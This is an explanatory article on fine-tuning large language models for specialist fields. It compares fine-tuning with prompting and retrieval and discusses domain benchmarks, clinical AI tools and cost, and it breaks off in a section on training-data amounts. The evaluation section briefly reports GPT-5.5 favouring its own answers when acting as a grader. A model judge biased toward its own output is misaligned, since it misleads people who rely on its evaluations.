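# Fine-tuning large language models on specialist data: what it improves, what it damages and where it falls short

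## What fine-tuning does to a pretrained language model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers first train it on a vast general collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is any further training on a narrower set of data chosen for a purpose. A law firm might use court judgments, a hospital its clinical notes, and a manufacturer its own manuals. The model before fine-tuning is called the starting model. People who fine-tune it hope for better answers in the specialist field and no losses elsewhere, but they do not always get both.

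### Tokens, weights and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words are usually a single token, while rare words, and often specialist terms, are split into several. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, splits "Immunoglobulin" into seven tokens, an example from *BioBERT* by Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019).

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the network uses its weights to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

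Training applies the same calculation to existing text, so the model's prediction can always be compared with the actual next token. The cross-entropy loss measures the error. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the loss at a single position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss for a passage is the average over all positions.

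Suppose a lease reads "The tenant shall keep the premises in good repair", and after "good" the model gives most of the probability to "condition" and only 0.05 to "repair". The loss at that position is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, which is equivalent to guessing among twenty equally likely tokens. If a weight update raises the probability of "repair" to 0.20, the loss falls to −ln 0.20, or about 1.6, which is equivalent to guessing among five. The loss would be zero if the model gave "repair" a probability of 1.

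The update itself works backwards from the loss. For every weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly; this quantity is the gradient. It then shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Lee and colleagues used rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005 when they trained their biomedical model for particular tasks. A real update usually moves a probability far less than the update in the lease example does.

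Tokens that the model predicts badly change its weights the most. The network gives each candidate token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This push is 0.95 for "repair" at the start, 0.80 after the update, and only 0.01 for a token that already had a probability of 0.99. Text that the model already predicts well therefore hardly changes it.

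But the model uses the same weights for every kind of text. A training step that makes "repair" more likely in leases also very slightly changes the model's predictions in recipes or computer code, and many thousands of such steps can gradually weaken or remove abilities the starting model had, which researchers call forgetting. LoRA, a popular precaution, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead.

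### Why a small amount of new data can be enough

A language model learns a great deal from predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with sentences whose last word is missing. To fill in "flowers" after a list of roses, dahlias and peonies, a model has to learn what kind of thing a dahlia is. To complete "The square root of 4 is", it needs some arithmetic, and to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*, it needs a fact about literature. It can learn prejudices the same way, for example if professors in its training text are nearly always "he". A pretrained model can therefore handle the grammar of a lease and has some idea of what a tenant is before it is fine-tuned on leases. Fine-tuning need only teach it how leases differ from other writing, such as their use of "good repair" instead of "good condition".

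In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) write that further training on a new kind of text "only needs to adapt to the idiosyncrasies of the target data". With 100 labelled film reviews, their pretrained model matched one they had trained from scratch on ten times as many. When they also trained it on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a model trained on a hundred times as many labelled reviews.

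Fine-tuning also takes far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the figures for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Pretraining the largest version of GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total arithmetic. Supervised training on example answers took 4.9, and the later training on human preferences took 60. Together, these two stages used less than 2% of the computation needed for pretraining, though this leaves out the cost of paying people to write and rank answers.

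*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tried to measure the difference fine-tuning makes by finding the shortest program that would bring a given model up to a target performance in mathematical reasoning, translation or instruction following. A few kilobytes could be enough. Models fresh from pretraining could often reach strong performance, but this took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developers' later training, programs of less than a kilobyte could be enough.

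These results concern abilities that general text gives models plenty of practice in. They do not carry over to knowledge of a statute that came into force after pretraining, or of a firm's unpublished procedures. There the difference includes the facts themselves, which no short program can extract from the weights because pretraining never put them there.

### Four kinds of further training

Right after pretraining, a model mostly just continues the text it receives. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such base models as unable to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Four kinds of further training can change that, or change what the model does in one field. They differ in the form of their training data and in what the update measures. The examples below all come from tenancy law.

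| Kind of training | One item of training data | What the update measures |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | The full text of a housing court's judgment | The loss on every token of the judgment |
| Supervised fine-tuning | "May the landlord keep the deposit to pay for repainting?", with a lawyer's answer | The loss on the tokens of the answer |
| Preference training | Two answers to that question, with a lawyer's mark on the better one | How far the model favours the better answer over the worse |
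| Reinforcement fine-tuning | "What is the last day on which this tenant can appeal?", with a program that checks the date | The score of each answer that the model generates |

Continued pretraining trains a model on new documents as if they had come at the end of the original collection. It can teach the model a field's vocabulary and phrasing and, with enough text, its facts. It does not teach the model to advise anyone, because a model trained on ten thousand court judgments learns to continue judgments rather than to reply to clients.

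Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but gives the model a prompt and computes the loss only on the answer. This is the natural way to teach a task or a house style, and OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide recommends it for classification, nuanced translation, fixed output formats and cases where the model fails to follow instructions. Its weakness is that the loss is computed token by token, regardless of which tokens matter most to the reader. If the right answer to a tenant's question is "60 days" and the model leans towards "30 days", the error counts as one token among perhaps two hundred, though it is the only one that matters to the tenant. Fine-tuning can also improve a model's manner without improving its knowledge. Türkoğlu cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which training on selected conversations raised a model's score in a conversation test, while its score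 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, changed little.

Preference training suits the qualities that experts recognise more easily than they can define, such as how much to hedge or which authority to cite first. The InstructGPT team had people rank answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions to update the first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the second model. Call the "gap" the log-probability of the better answer minus that of the worse. The DPO loss is then

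−ln σ(β × [gap now − gap in the starting model])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from where it began. The sample code in OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide sets β to 0.1. When training begins the two gaps are equal, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Once the gap has widened by 10, it is −ln σ(1), about 0.31. Nothing in the formula refers to the truth of either answer. If both state the wrong notice period, training on the pair will not put it right. OpenAI suggests supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, with DPO afterwards.

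In reinforcement fine-tuning, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the model generates its own answers instead of being given them, a grader scores each one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score applies to the whole answer, writing "30 days" instead of "60 days" can lose an answer all its credit. The method can teach a model how to work through problems, sometimes with large gains. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition during such training, with graders that checked only accuracy and format.

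Reinforcement learning has two requirements that specialist work often fails to meet. First, some of the model's attempts must succeed, because a batch in which every answer scores zero provides no signal for updating the weights. A model that has never seen the appeal rules will not guess them. Second, the grader must be reliable. A program can check a date, but judging whether a letter of advice is sound is harder, and the DeepSeek team listed tasks without reliable evaluation as an open problem.

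Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed applications from 2023 to 2025 and found a rapid shift towards pipelines that mix supervised and reinforcement training.

### Prompting and retrieval

Two alternatives to fine-tuning leave the weights unchanged. One is prompting, which means writing instructions, and perhaps some worked examples, into the text that the model receives. In the original GPT-3 experiments, examples in the prompt raised accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA from 64.3% to 71.2%. The model consulted no documents, so the examples must have helped it use what was already in its weights. Jurafsky and Martin mention that examples with wrong answers can still help, which suggests that examples mainly show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take. The effect lasts only as long as the prompt, and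 the next user starts with the same model.

Retrieval finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. A tenancy system, for example, might fetch the current statute and the disputed lease for the model to use in its answer. A major advantage is that people can update the documents without changing the model. In an experiment by Lewis and colleagues that Türkoğlu describes, a system with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly named 70% of a set of world leaders for 2016 but only 4% for 2018, and swapping the copy changed the answers without retraining. The weak point is the search, because a model given the wrong statute will probably base its answer on it. Retrieval can also be combined with fine-tuning, and Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned parts of their system to work with retrieved text.

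### From ULMFiT to models that already follow instructions

General training followed by specialist training took hold in language research with Howard and Ruder's ULMFiT. They pretrained a model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued on text from the task at hand, and finally trained it to classify that text. This cut the error by 18 to 24% against the best earlier systems on most of six test datasets. BERT followed later in 2018, trained to fill in randomly hidden words from the context on both sides. Lee and colleagues then continued pretraining BERT on biomedical text. The version trained on 4.5 billion words of PubMed abstracts beat BERT at spotting disease names, with an F1 score (which balances misses against false alarms, out of 100) of 89.7 against 85.6. It did worse than BERT on a small set of 355 gene–disease relations, at 79.7 against 84.6. The gains reported in their abstract,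 of 0.62, 2.80 and 12.24 points, are over the best earlier systems, not over BERT, so they do not measure what the biomedical text added.

By 2020 pretraining collections had grown so broad that it seemed further pretraining on specialist text might be unnecessary. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested this on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pretrained on 160 GB of text. They continued its pretraining separately on 2.1 to 8.1 billion tokens from each of four fields, then trained and tested each resulting model on two classification tasks from its field. As a control, they repeated each task with a model whose pretraining had continued on an unrelated field. The table shows one task from each field, along with the loss for predicting hidden words in that field's text before and after the continued pretraining.

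| Field | Loss | Task | F1, RoBERTa | F1, own field | F1, unrelated field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1.32 → 0.99 | Chemical–protein relations (ChemProt) | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Computer science papers | 1.63 → 1.34 | Purpose of a citation (ACL-ARC) | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| News | 1.08 → 1.16 | Topic of an article (AGNews) | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.10 → 1.93 | Helpfulness of a review | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |

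The two scientific fields shared the least vocabulary with RoBERTa's original training text and, on the whole, gained the most. News, which was already in that text, gained little. The exact size of the 12-point gain on citations is uncertain, because the test had only 139 items and RoBERTa's own score varied by nearly 6 points between runs. In the control, training on unrelated text usually made the model worse, which rules out the idea that any extra text would have helped. Gururangan and colleagues also found that it helped to continue pretraining on the task's own unlabelled text. In one comparison this ran nearly 60 times faster than training on the whole field, and on most tasks combining the two worked best. But the benefit was specific to the task. A model adapted to a different biomedical task scored 80.4 on ChemProt, below plain RoBERTa.

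All of these models sorted or labelled text, and none could hold a conversation. Since InstructGPT, the usual starting model has already had supervised, preference and often reinforcement training, so it can follow instructions and, more recently, use search tools. Specialist training can still help. Human raters of legal answers preferred Thomson-1.0-Large, the Thomson Reuters model described in *Thomson* (2026), to each rival in 54 to 64% of comparisons. However, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Specialist training can also damage the abilities that the starting model now has. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, the starting model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni made 2.9 searches on average and scored 0.194 out of 1 for its citations. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, the legal model built on it, made no searches and scored 0.005.

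## Testing whether a general model falls short, and choosing a remedy

Specialist training can make a model worse, as it did with OpenThai 2.0 Legal, so a firm should first find out what a general model gets wrong on the firm's own work. Preparing a hundred reference answers for this test takes an expert about a week (33 hours, at twenty minutes each). The firm can then choose a remedy based on the errors, many of which can be fixed more cheaply than by fine-tuning.

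### The test to run before any training

A good starting point is 100 or more questions that people in the field have asked, copied from emails, support tickets or search logs. That is enough to see which kinds of error are most common, though measuring a small gain takes many more. Invented questions tend to be tidier than real ones, and published exams have become too easy. OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool answers doctors' clinical questions, announced in September 2026 that its new model Darwin had answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test, which imitates the US medical licensing exam. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives scores of 99.1% to 99.7% for three general models on the same test, so the weakest missed about six questions.

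Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected real questions on a larger scale in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, sampling what US doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. They dropped follow-up questions, requests for translation or paperwork, and anything that might identify a patient, then had a model lightly reword the rest. They acknowledge that doctors may take particular kinds of question to a specialised tool, so the sample may not match what doctors ask in general. A firm that samples only its existing chatbot's logs has the same problem, and should add the questions that staff still take to a colleague.

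Experts should write the reference answers before they see any model's output, and should list the points an answer must contain. UpToDate, a clinical reference, tests its own AI tool this way. *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care* (Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues) describes 1,669 queries with more than 15,000 criteria, or about nine each, ranked by importance. In its mock example, on when to give anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation, an answer must mention an assessment of bleeding risk. The exact number of weeks of treatment after a cardioversion ranks one tier lower. A list like this exposes omissions that readers easily miss when they judge an answer by its general impression.

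The next step is to run the best general models available, preferably from two or three developers, each with a plain prompt and with a prompt that experts have written. The expert prompt should contain definitions, the order in which to consult authorities, any house rules that someone can put into words, and a few worked answers. The experts should develop it on a separate set of questions, because tuning it on the test questions will overstate the model's ability. The choice of prompt can make a large difference. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked models to write the conclusion of a medical meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, from its title alone. Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 2.10 out of 5 with a plain prompt, and 2.90 when the prompt made it break the title into sub-questions, answer those and revise its draft. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the 2.10 score would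 therefore credit the training with a gain that a prompt could deliver.

It is also worth testing each model on the same questions with the right documents pasted in by hand. If a wrong answer becomes right, the model lacked a fact. Even the best search system won't fix the answers that stay wrong.

The graders should not know which model wrote which answer, and the answers should be formatted alike. Length can still influence the graders. In the blind comparisons that Feng and colleagues had doctors make, GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its pairings and came last on every measure, and every system won more comparisons on accuracy than it lost when its answer was longer. A second model can do some of the grading, but only with care. When three general models repeated the doctors' comparisons, GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its ranking of the systems correlated negatively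 with the doctors' (−0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1). Pooling the three models' judgements did not help (−0.07). In *MedMeta*, by contrast, scores from a panel of three models correlated with human scores at 0.65 to 0.81. The tasks and measures differ, but the *MedMeta* panel also had a reference conclusion to compare each answer with, while Feng and colleagues' model graders had only the two answers. This is another reason to pay experts for reference answers. Even so, a single score from the *MedMeta* panel could differ from the human one by well over a point out of 5, so people should read the answers the decision depends on.

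### Five kinds of error

The cause of a wrong answer is rarely clear from reading it, because a model that lacks a fact and a model that misapplies one can produce the same confident paragraph. Sorting errors by what fixes them is safer. The examples below continue with a tenancy law clinic.

| Kind of error | Example | How to recognise it | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The answer leaves out the clinic's unpublished rule on waiving fees | The right document in the prompt corrects it | Retrieval |
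| Outdated fact | It gives a notice period of 30 days, which a recent statute raised to 60 | The current statute in the prompt corrects it | Retrieval |
| Unfamiliar term or format | It misreads "holding over" (staying on after a lease ends), or sets out a court form wrongly | A definition or a sample form corrects it | Better prompt |
| Unstated house judgement | It recommends suing over a small deposit when the clinic's lawyers would settle | The lawyers agree on the answer but cannot write a rule that produces it | Fine-tuning on labelled examples |
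| Faulty reasoning | It has the right rule and the right dates, and counts the deadline from the wrong day | It persists with every document and definition supplied, and a stronger model gets it right | Stronger model |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clinic tests 120 questions. The best general model gets 40 wrong with a plain prompt and 27 wrong with the expert one. Of those 27 errors, 12 are missing facts, 5 are outdated facts, 2 concern terms or format, 5 are matters of house judgement and 3 are faulty reasoning. With the right documents pasted in, 15 of the 17 factual errors disappear. Retrieval could therefore correct at most 15 errors, and a real search system will correct fewer. Fine-tuning is clearly suited to only the five errors of house judgement, about 4% of the questions, so the clinic has to decide whether correcting those is worth the cost.

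Retrieval suits facts better than fine-tuning does, mainly because facts change and documents are easy to replace. If the legislature amended the notice period again, a fine-tuned model would need new training to override both the old rule, which may have appeared thousands of times in its pretraining data, and the rule from its last fine-tuning. Retrieval also lets a reader check the source.

For terms and formats, a one-line definition or a single sample in the prompt is usually enough, and trying this takes an afternoon. *Context Matters* (2026), an article on automating invoice coding, ranks the techniques from least to most involved as prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning. Prompts have limited space, however, and the firm pays for every token of instruction on every call. If a format needs pages of explanation and the model handles thousands of documents a day, fine-tuning can teach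 the model the format so that the prompt no longer has to explain it.

The same article gives a good example of judgement that nobody has written down. A general model can read an invoice for lawn mowing and identify the supplier and the amount. It cannot tell which account this customer uses for gardening, or how the customer splits the cost over the properties it manages. The clerks who decide such things seldom follow a rule that a programmer could copy, but they leave behind thousands of coded invoices, which can serve as training data. The investment firm Bridgewater followed much the same principle when it fine-tuned models to filter documents. Before fine-tuning, it is worth trying to use the same records more cheaply, by fetching the few past invoices most like the new one and putting them in the prompt with their codes.

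If a general model falls short because its reasoning is faulty, the remedy is a stronger model, since domain text contains little that would teach a model to follow a long argument. Reinforcement fine-tuning can also help, but only with a reliable grader, whereas switching to a better general model takes a day.

### Retrieval or fine-tuning for missing facts

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retrieval in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). Using small models of the time, they found that retrieval got new facts into answers more reliably than continued pretraining did. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) describes similar later work, including an experiment by Balaguer and colleagues in which fine-tuning and retrieval worked well together.

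Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, repeated the comparison using events from 2024, after the models' pretraining had ended. They tested three models of about 7 billion weights each on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions, which two other models had written from Wikipedia's accounts of that year's events in the United States. Each question required combining several facts and had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The Mistral model scored 27.6% unaided, 32.0% after continued pretraining on the articles, and 65.4% when a search system gave it the four most relevant passages. The other two models followed the same pattern.

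Supervised fine-tuning did best, at 81.3% for Mistral and 88.4% for the best of the three models. These scores overstate the case for training, because the fine-tuned model had usually trained on the passage that a test question was about. Yang and colleagues cut the articles into short passages, and for each passage one model wrote two training questions and another wrote two test questions. A firm could get the same effect only by writing training questions on every fact its staff might ask about, and writing new ones when the facts changed. The supervised models also only had to pick one option from a list, which is easier than writing an answer. The result does show that questions and answers teach a small model facts far better than plain text does.

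*MedMeta* is the better test of specialist training itself, because two of its models differ mainly in that training. Google built MedGemma by further training its general model, Gemma, on medical data, and both versions tested had 27 billion weights. Ha and colleagues chose 81 meta-analyses published from 2018 to 2025 and asked every model for each one's conclusion under six conditions. Three models then scored the answers from 0 to 5 against the published conclusions.

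| Condition | Gemma | MedGemma | Gemini Flash 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only, plain prompt | 1.60 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| Title only, structured prompt | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.90 |
| Search of 25,000 abstracts, 5 per query | 2.37 | 2.68 | 3.03 |
| Search of 25,000 abstracts, 10 per query | 2.31 | 2.46 | 3.17 |
| All the right abstracts supplied | 2.58 | 2.72 | 3.16 |
| The right abstracts with their claims reversed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

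With the structured prompt and no documents, MedGemma led Gemma by 0.40, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). With all the right abstracts, the lead shrank to 0.14 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Documents helped more than specialist training did, adding 0.81 to Gemma's score and 0.54 to MedGemma's.

Two details complicate the conclusion that retrieval makes specialist training pointless. First, the medically trained model still led by 0.31 when the models had to work from five search results per query, though Ha and colleagues report no significance test for that condition. Perhaps medical training helps a model cope with imperfect search results, which are common in practice. Second, nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science, most with about two years' experience, scored 20 of the meta-analyses. Their scores gave gaps close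 to the earlier ones, 0.43 without documents and 0.15 with them, but neither was statistically significant on so few items.

In the last column, Gemini Flash 2.5, a general model, scored 2.90 when given only the title, at least as well as MedGemma did when given every relevant abstract. Moving to a stronger general model improved the score about as much as specialist training and perfect retrieval combined.

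*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls retrieval the default for firms whose questions concern documents the model's developer never trained on. Retrieval's weak point is still the search, and the bottom row of the table shows how much harm wrong documents can do. When Ha and colleagues reversed the findings in the abstracts given to the models, every model wrote up the false findings fluently and scored lower than it had with no documents. No model used what it had learned in pretraining to reject them.

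Retrieval can also fail on ordinary documents. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that search systems cut documents into pieces and return only the few that rank highest, so evidence can arrive incomplete. The prompt also has limited room for passages, and models can overlook or misread the relevant lines in a long one. In a lease, the rule on subletting may be in clause 3 and the exception in clause 14, and a search that returns only clause 3 leads to a wrong answer with an accurate citation. Better indexing can fix this kind of retrieval error without training.

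Retrieval also doesn't entirely stop a model from drawing on its own memory. UpToDate instructs its AI tool to use only UpToDate's articles. Dardas and colleagues checked 15,681 statements from the tool's answers and found 608 (3.9%) that might have come from elsewhere, though their test has a false-positive rate of 1 to 4%. Ido Wolf, who directs the oncology division at Ichilov Medical Center in Tel Aviv, wrote in *A surprise in the AI world* (The Jerusalem Post) that confining models to a set list of literature and guidelines sometimes made their answers worse, but he gave no figures.

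### Specialist models that general models overtook

A specialist model that beats today's general models may lose to next year's, as happened in medicine. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with only 345 million weights, fine-tuned for each task, substantially outperformed larger general models working from prompts. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that medical models still beat general ones of the same size on clinical reasoning, but GPT-4 beat both groups on every dataset. Narrow labelling was an exception, with GPT-4 scoring an F1 of 71.3 at spotting disease names and the best system built for that job scoring 90.0.

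In March 2023, Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on about half financial and half general text. GPT-4 came out the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two models' published scores in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), and GPT-4 was ahead on most of the financial tasks that allowed a comparison. Because Bloomberg did not fine-tune an existing model, the comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning, but it shows that an advantage gained by training on a whole field's text can be short-lived.

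A fine-tuned model can also fall short because its starting model is outdated. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, most medical models scored below their general counterparts. *BRIDGE* attributes this partly to the outdated models they were built on and partly to their training on journal articles, which read very differently from patient records.

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general models with InnoSpark-235B, which its developers fine-tuned for teaching, and a variant of it with additional safety training. Two of the test's four parts are "basic education", which covers tasks such as explaining a topic or tutoring a simulated student, and "cultivation", which covers educational judgement, such as choosing the best response to a struggling pupil. All scores are out of 100.

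| Part of the test | Seven general models | InnoSpark-235B | Safe-InnoSpark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 83.2–93.4 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| Safety | 70.2–89.7 | 78.0 | 87.6 |
| Basic education | 79.2–94.6 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| Cultivation | 69.5–75.3 | 65.9 | 65.2 |

The two education models came last on judgement and ranked in the middle on basic teaching, where they beat two of the general models. Their weakness in general capability was mostly in competition mathematics. InnoSpark solved fewer than one in five of those problems, while the strongest general models solved more than nine in ten on some years' papers.

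These scores call for caution because basic education has only 45 items. The test also leaves out the model InnoSpark was built from, so the scores cannot separate the effect of the training from that of an older starting model. But three of the researchers behind ELBench also co-wrote the paper on InnoSpark's training, so the test was probably not designed to make InnoSpark look bad. ELBench reports that general models matched or passed the education models within months, through ordinary version updates.

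Jiang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the other cases. Specialisation lasts best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, because training then has a clear target. A program cannot check whether teaching is good. Much of the content of textbooks and lesson plans is also public and already in the pretraining text, so the next general model learns from it with far more computation.

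By that reasoning, tuning on a firm's private habits should stay useful longer than tuning on a whole profession's literature, because general models never see those habits. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary of a Financial Times article, likewise reports that models tuned for medicine, law or finance are often soon overtaken, while tuning for an individual firm could give a more durable advantage. That advantage is still a forecast, and a firm would have to rerun its test with each new generation of general models to know whether it lasts.

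### General models against dedicated clinical tools

The most publicised comparison of this kind, by Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It tested two clinical tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, against three general models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dennstädt reports the scores in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site Heise. On 500 exam questions from MedQA, the general models got 90.2 to 97.4% right, and the clinical tools got 89.6 and 88.4%. On 500 items from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors, the general models earned 77.0 to 88.0 points, and the clinical tools earned 62.6 and 61.3.

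The third part used 100 questions that doctors at the hospital had put to its in-house GPT system. Twelve doctors rated the answers blind from 1 to 4, with three doctors scoring each answer. The general models averaged 3.52 to 3.62, the AI summary in an ordinary Google search 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. Safety ratings did not differ significantly.

This does not prove that specialist training is ineffective, because we don't know how the tools were trained. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the companies do not publish their tools' architecture, base models or training. The tools also seem to differ in design. According to Dardas and colleagues, UpToDate Expert AI relies on a system prompt and several rounds of retrieval from UpToDate's own articles, and should decline to answer if it finds nothing relevant. That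 probably explains why it refused 19% of the hospital's questions. OpenEvidence also retrieves from medical journals, but the company says it coordinates its own medically specialised models as well. Its co-founder Daniel Nadler described one of them, an oncology model then in training, in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*.

The study therefore compared finished products, and fine-tuning may have contributed little to the performance of at least one of them. Testing the effect of fine-tuning would require comparing the same starting model with and without the specialist training, as *MedMeta* does with its pair of Gemma models.

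Both companies criticized the study. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the paper's reviewers had raised the most serious technical problem, which was that the general models' pretraining data may have included the MedQA and HealthBench answers. The researchers responded by adding the hospital's questions. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the team had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required.

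Feng and colleagues later got the opposite result. In their study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 questions, each within their own specialty, and OpenEvidence did best on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to even, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the participants, and only 1.8% of the doctors it emailed responded. Independent researchers did the statistical analysis and fixed their methods in advance.

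Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies and finished on opposite sides of OpenEvidence, so newer models do not explain the reversal. The choice of questions explains part of it at most, because both teams used HealthBench, and OpenEvidence trailed badly there in one study and led in the other. But the HealthBench answers were graded differently. A panel of AI models scored each answer in the *Nature Medicine* study, while doctors compared two answers side by side in the other. OpenEvidence may also have improved between the studies. The teams also drew their real questions from different doctors, one from users of a hospital chatbot and the other from users of OpenEvidence, and in each case the winner was the kind of tool those doctors had chosen for the question.

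A hospital can choose between the two kinds of tool by testing both on the same questions from its own wards and having its own doctors grade the answers, since neither paper settles the choice for it.

### Cost, speed, privacy and control

A firm may have good reasons to fine-tune even if a general model answers every question correctly, and the usual one is cost. A small model uses less computation per answer than a large one and may do as well on a narrow, repetitive task. An article that O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reissued in 2026 gives examples. LiteResearcher, a model with 4 billion weights, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search benchmarks, and the smallest model in the Docling family, which converts PDFs to text, has 258 million weights. A common way to build such a model is distillation, in which a large model labels thousands of the firm's documents and the small one learns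 to reproduce the labels. *Context Matters* stresses that the aim of distillation is to save time and money, since the small model mostly inherits the large one's quality. Speed matters most when a person is waiting for the answer or one job needs hundreds of calls to the model.

Privacy alone is a weak reason to fine-tune, because a firm can avoid sending client files to anyone else by running a general model on its own computers. The O'Reilly article lists general models that run on a single consumer graphics card, including Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT-OSS 20B. Fine-tuning on confidential records also adds a risk, because the model can leak what it learned from them.

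Control is similar. A firm that hosts its own model decides when the model changes, whereas an outside supplier can alter or withdraw one. The firm can also restrict the model to valid outputs, such as account codes that exist. In the article's chess example, enforcing legal moves is easy for someone with access to the code that runs the model, and hard through a chatbot's standard interface.

Whether fine-tuning saves money depends on volume. The following sum is illustrative and its prices are invented. Suppose that gathering data, training and testing a small model cost 200,000 dollars, that the general model costs 0.020 dollars per task and that the tuned one costs 0.002. Each task then saves 0.018 dollars, and

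200,000 ÷ (0.020 − 0.002) ≈ 11.1 million tasks

before the firm breaks even. An insurer that sorts 50,000 documents a day would get there in about seven months. A law firm with 1,000 queries a day would need thirty years.

The break-even point is sensitive to its assumptions. It rises to 25 million tasks if the general model's price falls to 0.010 dollars per task, or if the price holds but the tuned model makes one extra mistake in every 500 tasks and each mistake costs five dollars to fix. If the firm retrains every year for 60,000 dollars, it needs 3.3 million tasks a year to cover that cost. The fairest comparison is often with a small general model with a good prompt, because it may cost nearly as little per task and avoids the initial 200,000 dollars.

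## How much training data is needed, and of what quality

The 200,000 dollars in that calculation had to pay for data as well as training and testing. How much data a firm needs depends mostly on what it wants to teach the model. A few hundred examples can teach it to fill in a form, while teaching it a whole field can take billions of tokens. The table gives orders of magnitude based on published experiments.

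| Purpose | Amount of data | A tenancy clinic's version |
|---|---|---|
| A format or a narrow judgement | Hundreds to a few thousand examples | Sorting incoming letters by urgency |
| Broad behaviour | A thousand excellent and varied examples at the very least, more often tens of thousands | Answering any client's question in the clinic's manner |
| A body of knowledge | Hundreds of millions to billions of tokens | Knowing a country's housing law |

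### Formats and narrow judgements

Extracting predefined facts from one kind of document takes the fewest training examples. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with 8 billion weights, matched a second human annotator after training on only 43 prostate reports. It needed between 72 and 100 for the other three kinds of report. Each training run took one to three hours on a single graphics card, which would have cost at most 2.40 dollars to rent, so almost all of the expense was in labelling the reports.

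Tasks that require judgement usually need more examples. *SFT-TA* (2025), on models that identify themes in text, found the largest gain between 100 and 300 examples and little improvement between 300 and 900. Among the models in *SynthEHR-eviction* that detect evictions in patients' records, Qwen2.5 7B scored an F1 of 0.75 with 200 examples, 0.85 with 3,000 and 0.91 with 5,000, then fell back to 0.85 with 10,000.

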